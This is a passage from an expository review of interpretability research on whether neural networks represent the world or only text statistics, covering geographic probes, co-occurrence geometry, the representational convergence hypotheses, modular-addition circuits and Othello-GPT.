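| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
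| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The non-linear probe, a small network with 256 hidden units, scored barely higher than the linear one, so the information is available in linear form. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Pythia models scored much lower, probably because they were trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on two trillion. Adding a question about the place's location made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

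A probe can also produce a map that the network doesn't contain. If the network records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn a latitude for each country and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained the probe with one whole country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out boroughs of New York raised the error to 0.43, close to guessing, while leaving out centuries of historical figures barely changed it. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, since a hierarchy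 of regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

They also found single neurons that track place or date. Setting one such neuron in the 7B model to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off another neuron worsened its predictions most in passages such as one that describes Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model evidently uses these neurons, but the experiments can't show whether their target is the world or the text, because "Europe" is both the true continuation and the likely one.

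None of the controls compared the model's map with the statistics of place names. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough coordinates from such statistics, but only for a few hundred well-known cities. One study they cite, by Louwerse and Benesh, found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, so a text can contain a map of a place that does not exist.

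### Circles and maps from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such maps mathematically. They start with word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant score is approximately

score(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

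where P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words close together. The score is zero if they meet only as often as chance would predict. In the simplest case, the model learns vectors whose products reproduce these scores: multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results gives the score for the two words.

The main assumption is that the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same score as June and August. Counts from Wikipedia fit this well. A made-up example with four seasons shows what follows. Let each season have a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce the scores:

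| | Shared part | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| Summer | 0.71 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

For winter and spring, the shared part contributes 0.5 and the third coordinate contributes −0.1, for a total of 0.4. In a plot of the first and second coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The third coordinate moves them alternately up and down. With twelve months, the same mathematics produces the ripples that researchers have seen in language models. Years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve.

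The theory also explains why linear probes work. When the best probe reads r coordinates, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for evenly spaced items on a timeline and 1/√r for evenly spaced items on a map. The predicted shapes fit both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of large language models, but the proofs cover only the word vectors. A large model can do things that fixed vectors can't, such as use context to tell whether "May" is a month.

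Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "seventeen" did not help. In the theory, the time of year is a hidden variable that affects so much of the vocabulary that deleting the scores among the twelve months hardly matters.

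This result weakens the evidence for a model of the world in one respect, because a circle or a map in a language model may show little more than that the model has learned word counts. By the "learned" condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, much of that structure should then be attributed to the text.

But the counts have this structure because people ski in winter. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, trace the causal chain. Things occur together in people's experience, people write about them together, and the network learns which words go together. On this view, Karkada and colleagues have explained how the structure of the world gets into the network. Their explanation is compatible with the network having a model of the world, but it doesn't establish that the network has one, because a system can contain structure that comes from the world without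 using it to represent the world. For example, a tree's rings are wider in wet years, but the tree does not use them as a record of rainfall.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that similar shapes can arise in two ways. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Its vectors for the months formed a circle, which helped with the compression because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". When they gave the network more room, the circle disappeared and each month got its own direction. The months were still cyclical, but mirroring the cycle no longer helped the network.

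Another network was trained to give the direction from one American city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no pair was more frequent than another. The network still developed a map, from which a linear probe located unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the activation directions that held the coordinates left accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% for the intact network. Removing only those directions reduced it to 22%, about the level of random guessing among four quadrants. This map can't be a by-product of word counts, and the network needs it because the task is about relative position. The two cases would look the same in a plot of the activations.

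### Whether images can break the tie

A network that learns from photographs has no access to word counts, so if its internal structure matches a language model's, the world might seem to be the only thing the two have in common. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, using 14 vision models and 14 language models. They represented each concept by its average activations over many images and each word by its average activations over many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of the pairs to find the rotation that best maps the image representations to the word representations, then tested it on the rest.

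For the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest to the rotated image vector in 64% of cases, out of 79,059 candidates. It was the nearest in about 5%. The strongest baseline, which described words only by their length and frequency, reached 0.6%. Larger language models matched better. Words with one meaning matched better than words with four or more (57% against 25%), presumably because an average over several meanings matches no single kind of picture. Training on labelled photographs might have given the best vision model human categories, but a model trained only to fill in missing patches of images still reached about 55%.

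The match is real but partial. Like Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that the number of shared nearest neighbours drops as the collection grows, in this case to millions of items, but it finds no such drop between two models of the same kind. The shared structure is therefore mostly coarse. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues needed paired examples to find the rotation and could not get existing methods to work without them. Ramidi and Scharp report that a later study by Schnaus and colleagues matched ten image classes to their names without pairs and classified 51% of images correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

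Huh and colleagues drew the boldest conclusion from results of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). As Ramidi and Scharp explain, its formal argument treats the world as a series of events, and pictures and sentences as observations of them. It assumes that each event has exactly one observation in each medium, and that each observation corresponds to exactly one event. Two events then occur together exactly as often as their pictures do, and as often as their descriptions do. Networks that learn to reproduce the co-occurrence scores, which Karkada and colleagues also use, will end up with the same vectors apart from a rotation.

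If descriptions matched events one to one, the statistics of text and the statistics of the world would be isomorphic, and comparing structures could not show which one a network models. The two targets can be separated only because real text leaves out most events and describes a few of them thousands of times.

### Why agreement does not fix the target

Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure exists but deny that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. Dragons don't exist, yet the English word "dragon" has a vector close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and its Portuguese equivalent and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours. Other shared concepts, such as hot and cold, may reflect the observer more than the world, since lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in hot water.

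These objections work against the claim about fundamental reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a more modest reading, on which models converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data. The objections are less effective against this reading, because the people who write about dragons and draw them are part of what produces the data.

Landau and Keren's own objection, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, applies to the modest reading too. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in bad light. Its occurrences alone can't show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light" and is always right. A second network with the same pattern of responses would match the first perfectly, but that wouldn't settle the question. Landau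 and Keren conclude that the hypothesis needs a task-based version, which would examine what the shared states contribute to success.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the agreement. They argue that systems develop similar representations to the extent that their senses, data and goals overlap. "Umwelt" is a term from biology for the part of the world that matters to a particular animal. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red, and a bigger brain would not give it human vision. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, often to recognise categories that people named. Vision and language models therefore share more than the world, because people selected both the pictures and the words.

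Bosch and colleagues predict that systems with different needs will have systematically different representations, whereas on the Platonic view most differences are errors that will disappear as models improve. Differences between species support Bosch and colleagues' prediction. A more direct test would compare networks trained on data from outside human life, but hardly anyone has done this. Bosch and colleagues also accept that all animals may represent some things, such as solid obstacles, so the dispute is about how much is universal.

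*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that non-language models are converging on the structure of language. Its evidence comes from a similarity measure whose result depends on the direction of comparison. Across 58 models, the measure shows an asymmetry towards language, which the paper attributes to language models' more compact representations. But that difference in compactness could produce the asymmetry even if other models were not converging on language, so the evidence for convergence is weak.

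### If Poland moved its capital

Williams also argues that the target depends on the task, since a match with the target must help to explain success. Following Shea, Williams holds that the task in turn depends on the process that made the system behave as it does. For example, frogs snap at small dark flying things, and natural selection preserved this habit because those things were usually food. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet was small, dark and flying. For a language model, that process is training.

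Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still correct if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

A model's first stage of training rewards it only for predicting the next word. This stage rewards a common falsehood as much as an equally common truth, so Williams concludes that the model's task at this point is to produce likely text. Many developers then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict these preferences, and use its scores to adjust the model. Because raters prefer answers that are helpful and true, truth has helped to cause the model's behaviour, and its task can include getting the facts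 right.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because raters reward answers they believe. In the example, most of them would still prefer "Warsaw". Training favours the truth when raters check their facts and common opinion when they rely on memory, and the model's answers correlate with both. This is Fodor's problem again, and the solution may differ between subjects.

The task alone also doesn't determine what the internal states model. Williams points out that a network trained only to predict words might use the real geography as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer. Similarly, a model trained on ratings might succeed by using patterns of wording. The task determines how to measure success, but an experiment has to show whether matching the world or matching the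 text contributes to it.

### Checkable answers and tools

Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check and on tasks that use tools such as a web browser. Williams mentions a robot and a browser agent only as systems outside the argument's scope, but the reasoning extends to them.

| What gives the feedback | What it rewards | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
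| The next word of a text | The usual wording | Succeeds |
| Human raters | Whatever the raters accept | Succeeds until they hear the news |
| A stored answer key | Agreement with the key | Succeeds until someone updates it |
| A real delivery to the government | Arrival at the right office | Fails |

An automatic check does not guarantee that the target is the world. A geography quiz with an outdated answer key rewards outdated answers. Programming is a better case because the checker runs the code, so success depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it. A program that looks plausible but crashes gets no reward. However, much training with tools takes place in simulations, and a simulated Poland with outdated records would also reward a delivery to Warsaw.

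Tools can also make an internal match less important. A model that looks up the capital before it sends the document will succeed after the move, even if its internal states still pair Poland with Warsaw, because its success depends on the actual capital rather than on its stored geography. Training on one kind of task may also leave other parts of the network unchanged. If a map of place names formed during next-word training and plays no role in programming, learning to program gives no reason to reinterpret the map. One network may therefore model the world in some of its states and the text in others.

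### Moving the states towards one target or the other

Williams would decide between the world and the text by strengthening and weakening the network's match to the structure of each in turn and comparing the effects on performance. Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023 with the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe for latitude and longitude to shift the activations for a city's name towards or away from the city's true position. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and shifting them closer helped slightly.

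Williams argues that Chen and colleagues should have measured the probability of the words that people write instead of scoring the answers against the facts, because both models had learned only to predict text. Williams also criticizes them for testing only the real geography, which leaves open the possibility that the structure of the text had a larger effect.

Testing whether a model's internal state mirrors the world or the text requires cases where the two differ in structure. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". But most writers follow "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", so a model that predicts text well has to follow the facts there rather than the simple counts. The world should therefore be compared with the full pattern of what people write in each context, which is much closer to the facts than co-occurrence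 counts are. Widespread mistakes would make better test cases, because what people write then differs from the facts. If the later layers start from the facts and then add the usual mistake, moving the activations towards the facts should improve the model's predictions of what people write, whereas if the layers rely on the wording alone, the same change should make those predictions worse.

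## Two networks judged from start to finish

Geography is a hard case because nobody can write down the world exactly, or the full pattern of what people write about it. Arithmetic and board games are easier because a few exact rules generate every training example. Researchers have looked especially closely at two such networks, a small transformer that adds numbers on a clock face and a larger one, Othello-GPT, that predicts moves in Othello. The same questions apply to both. What is the target, and which maps may the researcher use? How much of the target does the match preserve? Does the network use the match, and do its states change as the target does?

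### Numbers as rotations

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. On a twelve-hour clock, P is 12, 12 o'clock counts as 0, and 9 + 5 = 2. The target is the set of whole numbers from 0 to P − 1 together with this addition.

The rotations of a circle have the same structure. Pair each number a with the rotation

ρ(a) = a × 360° / P

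so that 9 goes with 270 degrees and 5 with 150. Together the two rotations make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees goes with 2. The same holds for every pair of numbers:

ρ(a + b) = ρ(a) + ρ(b)

as long as full turns don't count. Each number has its own rotation and none of the P rotations is left over, so the pairing is an isomorphism. It preserves an operation, whereas the matches for colours and cities preserved distances or neighbours.

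One can also make each step k times as large, where k is called the frequency. With k = 5, each hour is a rotation of 150 degrees. Twelve such steps still reach all twelve positions, so the pairing is still an isomorphism, although 0 and 1 are now far apart. With k = 2, the numbers 1 and 7 share the same rotation of 60 degrees, so the pairing is only a homomorphism. If P is prime, every k from 1 to P − 1 gives an isomorphism.

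### Five circles in a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these pairs and did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

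The trained network turns each number into a list of 128 activations. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves, found appreciable strength at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered to the rest of the network. At each of these, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π times the frequency, divided by 113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The network then combines the points for a and b as follows:

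cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the twelve-hour clock, the point for 9 is (0, −1) and the point for 5 is (−0.87, 0.5). The first line gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

In the last step, each candidate answer c receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the five frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct sum. With only one circle, the correct answer would win by a very narrow margin. At frequency 52, for example, the candidate that is 50 too high lies right next to the correct answer and scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. Over all five circles, with equal weights, that candidate scores 0.11 and the correct answer scores 5.

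### What counts as evidence here

The maps here are very simple. A linear probe reads off two coordinates, and the function from the target to the model is a cosine and a sine. But finding the circle for a single number with a linear probe is weak evidence. The input has a separate entry for each of the 113 numbers, so a linear function of the input can put the numbers in any positions, including on a circle. The circle for *a* therefore does not count as learned by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

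The circle for the sum counts as learned, because it depends on products of functions of a and b, which no linear function of the input can produce. But it isn't emergent in their sense, because a linear function can recover it from the output scores, so the task nearly forces the network to have it.

More impressively, the network contains little else. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost everything that passes from the neurons to the output. The predicted wave explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations along each direction. The sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency.

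The match does not include the ordinary order of the numbers. On the circle with frequency 52, 0 and 1 lie 166 degrees apart, while 0 and 50 are neighbours. Distances on this circle therefore correspond poorly to distances on a number line. The network can still add correctly, because modular addition does not depend on that order.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the circles. When they kept only the ten directions, its error measure fell by half, so everything else had been doing slight harm. When they removed the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The relations between the points matter too, at least if the network follows the procedure above. Swapping the points for 5 and 6 on the twelve-hour circle, for example, would make 9 + 5 combine 270 and 180 degrees and come out as 3 instead of 2.

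In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network learned to answer the training pairs without relying on these frequencies, much like a lookup table. Over the next 8,000 passes it came to depend on them, but its accuracy on new pairs was still poor, so someone who tracked only that accuracy would not have noticed the model forming.

### The Pizza

A network that places numbers on a circle can add them in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza. It compares two transformers with P = 59, both of which placed the numbers on circles. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply one quantity by another, and the other had constant attention, which can only add the two points together.

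The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two points. On the twelve-hour clock, 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees, and their midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. For 1 + 1, both points are at 30 degrees, and so is the midpoint. Both sums are 2, and both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and the region closest to a line forms two opposite slices of the pizza. In general, the midpoint is

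cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

To find the answer, the network needs to double the angle. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420, which is the same direction as 60, and doubling 30 also gives 60. Simple units can do this easily without multiplying the inputs, because an operation like taking an absolute value is enough.

The procedure fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Near-opposite pairs are also difficult, because the score for each candidate is

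|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is then close to zero. With P = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the nearest cases the factor is only 0.03.

This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the two procedures apart. When they isolated a single circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network answered 33% of the sums correctly with one circle and 91% with three, because different circles have different opposite pairs and so make up for one another's failures. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to answer every sum correctly.

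A probe of the circles for the input numbers could not have revealed any of this, because the two networks represent those numbers in the same way. In an ideal Clock, the sum determines all the output scores, whereas in a Pizza with enough circles, the sum determines the answer but the scores also depend on the difference between a and b. A model that contains only the sum is therefore causal for the Pizza's choice of answer but not causally complete.

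### Whether the two procedures are really one

Later work has found more in common between the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both procedures to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on one circle, and several circles together single out one answer. This works even when P is prime and has no factors to divide by. But the algorithm they describe is abstract, and the Clock and the Pizza could carry it out in different ways, so the result doesn't show that their detailed steps are the same.

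Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the detailed steps are nearly the same too. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of trained networks. If each neuron receives a cosine of a plus a cosine of b, with both waves shifted by the same amount, then the neurons for one frequency form the disc of midpoints that the Pizza requires. The networks with ordinary attention also had this disc, including the network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of a Clock. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

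They also trained networks that receive the two points side by side instead of added together. These networks keep all four coordinates, which form the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, and it has a weakness on opposite pairs that the doughnut lacks.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in the same way, but some differences remain. The disc is in the neurons' inputs and the rotation that Nanda and colleagues measured is in their outputs, so a network can have both. Zhong and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. The network with ordinary attention scored 0.85 and the one with constant attention scored 0.17. Perhaps both networks follow one general procedure but differ in how thoroughly they remove this unwanted dependence.

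Work from 2026 studies how the circles arise and what else they can do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network ends up with to its random initial weights. Two networks may therefore have different circles and still mirror addition equally well, because every frequency gives an isomorphism when P is prime.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still treats the Clock and the Pizza as alternatives, and extends the analysis to multiplication. With P = 7, where only remainders after division by 7 count, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. The numbers form a clock again when they are arranged by exponent. An earlier study of transformers trained on such problems had reported a mix of all frequencies with no clear pattern. Reordering the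 numbers can reveal structure, although a researcher who tried enough orders would find some by luck.

The modular addition networks mirror the numbers and their addition almost completely, and they use this match. If a is treated as the present state and b as an instruction to move b places on, the networks also match one step of the dynamics. They do not mirror the numbers' ordinary order, and the match between the circles and the numbers does not show which procedure a network uses to add them. The networks also stop after a single addition, so the experiments don't show whether errors would build up over many.

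### A board the network never sees

Othello is a two-player game with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change many squares, and whether a move is legal depends on how discs are arranged along several lines.

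Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top predicted move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network.

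Memorization alone can't explain the low error rate. In a further experiment, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The target is the state of the board after each move, with each square empty, black or white. The text reflects the world more closely here than it did for geography, because in random games the possible next moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. There are therefore no popular mistakes for the network to copy.

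### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that a linear probe did little better on the trained network than on one with random connection strengths. A small non-linear network did far better as a probe, so they concluded that the trained network encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then tried different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, calling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

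| Probe | Labels | Network | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | random | 26.7% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | trained | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | random | 25.4% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | trained | 1.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | trained | 0.4% |

Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even if the network encodes both perfectly.

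The first linear probes had therefore failed because of the researchers' labels. Newman's argument gives some reason to be suspicious of any new set of labels, but this one is a single short rule that applies to all 64 squares in every game. The rule also fits the network's attention heads, some of which attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

Part of this match follows directly from the input. A square that starts empty is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves, so a linear function of the input can compute whether it's occupied. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could read this almost perfectly after the network's first attention step. Who owns a disc depends on which discs later moves have turned over, so this part of the board is learned. It's also emergent, because the list of legal moves doesn't determine the board. Two boards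 can allow the same moves and differ in a disc that none of those moves involves.

### How much of the board the match preserves

The low error rates show that the activations preserve what is on nearly every square, but not that the network represents the squares as a board. Sixty-four separate probes would work just as well if the network kept 64 unrelated records. Li, Hopkins and colleagues drew the directions their probes used and joined the ones for neighbouring squares. The result looked somewhat like a grid, but a random network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so some of the pattern appears without training.

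*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for more of this structure. Squares and colours are distinct concepts, so the probe combines a part for the square with a part for what is on it, instead of learning every combination separately. If the probe works, the directions share a structure that unrelated records would lack. That would be a stronger finding than accuracy on single squares, but it would not show whether neighbouring squares on the board have neighbouring codes.

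The match holds across several model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all the models learned the layout of the board and had very similar board features, with an accuracy of up to 99% in a test that used no labelled examples. They call this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies gave. The agreement between models shows that the result is general, but it can't show that any of them uses its internal board.

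### Changing one disc

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They repeated the change in several successive layers so that later layers could not restore the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

Across 1,000 cases, the change reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are far from anything in the training data, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for them.

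Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results with a much simpler change. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. To erase a disc, they added the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02.

These experiments also provide evidence about whether the network uses relations between discs, since a move's legality depends on how several discs are positioned. The network's predictions change to fit the whole altered arrangement. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also measured how much each square affected a prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if good moves depend on the whole board.

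The board representation doesn't account for everything the network does, though. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg recorded the first layer in which the probe decoded the whole board correctly and the first in which the network had the legal moves right. From about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves were often right in an earlier layer than the board. That shouldn't happen if the network always computes the board first and then derives the moves from it.

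This may be because most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a rough rule is often enough. The same order appeared when the researchers required only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made the moves legal. But changing a disc still worked in the second half of the game, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, which would make the board causal but not causally complete.

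### Many local rules

The network's record of the board turns out to be the product of many small rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a neuron, found by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that fires after a move that traps discs and updates the network's record of those discs. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron of this kind shifts the record for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't apply the same rule anywhere else on the board. It also fires by mistake when a disc on B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the result.

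Other neurons recognise patterns that make a particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for them by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the board. According to Cao and colleagues, this search found that the neurons detecting trapped discs are mainly in layers 5 and 6. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Othello-GPT as a network that has a world model and also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

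Whether these local rules mean that the network has no model of the game depends on the target. If the target is the board, the rules describe how the network builds its model, and a model can have many small parts. A pocket calculator adds with thousands of switches, none of which can add on its own. The network also has too few layers to replay the game one move at a time, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out would take about as many layers as the game has moves. It has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to do most of the work in parallel, and many local checks at once are a natural way to do that.

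When the record of one disc was changed, the predictions changed to fit the new board almost without error, so the later layers must rely heavily on a shared record. The claim about the board would fail if each rule used the list of moves separately and the results were never combined, but then the change would have left most of the predictions as they were.

If the target is the rules of Othello, the network's local rules do count against the claim. The game has one rule for trapping discs, which applies to every square and in every direction. The network appears to have learned many separate versions, and it could have a good version for one corner and a poor one for another. So it mirrors the rule's results but not its generality. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a more general procedure alongside the local ones.

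### From one board to the next

Freeborn takes the target to be the whole process by which moves change the board, so the network has to match the dynamics too. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found something that looks like a rule for change. The activations record both the board and which discs the last move flipped, and a linear probe can read the flipped discs well. Someone who knew the previous board and which discs had changed could work out the new board.

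But like the transformers trained on Mess3, the network seems to recompute most of its state from the whole sequence. Its successive boards follow the rules of the game closely, even though it doesn't compute each one from the last.

Cao and colleagues studied how well the states follow the rules. They added up the probability that the network gave to all illegal moves. This total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% at move 58. The rise is compatible with the very low error rate from 2022, because that rate counted only the network's most probable move.

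They also fed the network games that contained an illegal move, and trained linear probes to detect it. The probes could distinguish three kinds of violation: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move that would have been legal only for the opponent. A simpler signal was that the distance between the activations for consecutive moves tended to shrink after an illegal move. A score based on this change ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The network's states are therefore sensitive to violations of the rules, but Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether this sensitivity affects what the network does.

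The training data matter a great deal, as they did for the taxi routes. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games did not treat the same board as the same state, since it would predict a move after one sequence of play and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Anyone judging Othello-GPT should therefore specify which version they mean.

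The version of the network trained on random games mirrors what is on nearly every square, from the point of view of the player to move, and uses this record to predict legal moves. It has no single general rule that mirrors the game's rule for trapping discs, and late in the game it sometimes predicts moves before its record of the board is complete.

| Step | Modular addition | Othello-GPT, trained on random games |
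|---|---|---|
| Target | The numbers from 0 to P − 1 and their addition | The state of all 64 squares after each move |
| Allowed maps | Linear probes for a cosine and a sine. The circle for the sum is learned but not emergent | Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Ownership is both learned and emergent |
| Amount preserved | Nearly all of addition, on several circles. Ordinary order is lost | The contents of up to 99.6% of squares. The layout of the board is less certain |
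| Use | Without the circles, the network does worse than guessing | Changing one disc changes the predicted moves to fit. Shortcuts also play a part late in the game |
| Dynamics | One addition matches one rotation. Nobody has tested longer chains | The states follow the game closely, but the network rebuilds most of the board at each move |
| Verdict | A nearly complete match, which leaves the method of adding open | A partial match, good for the board and weaker for the rules |
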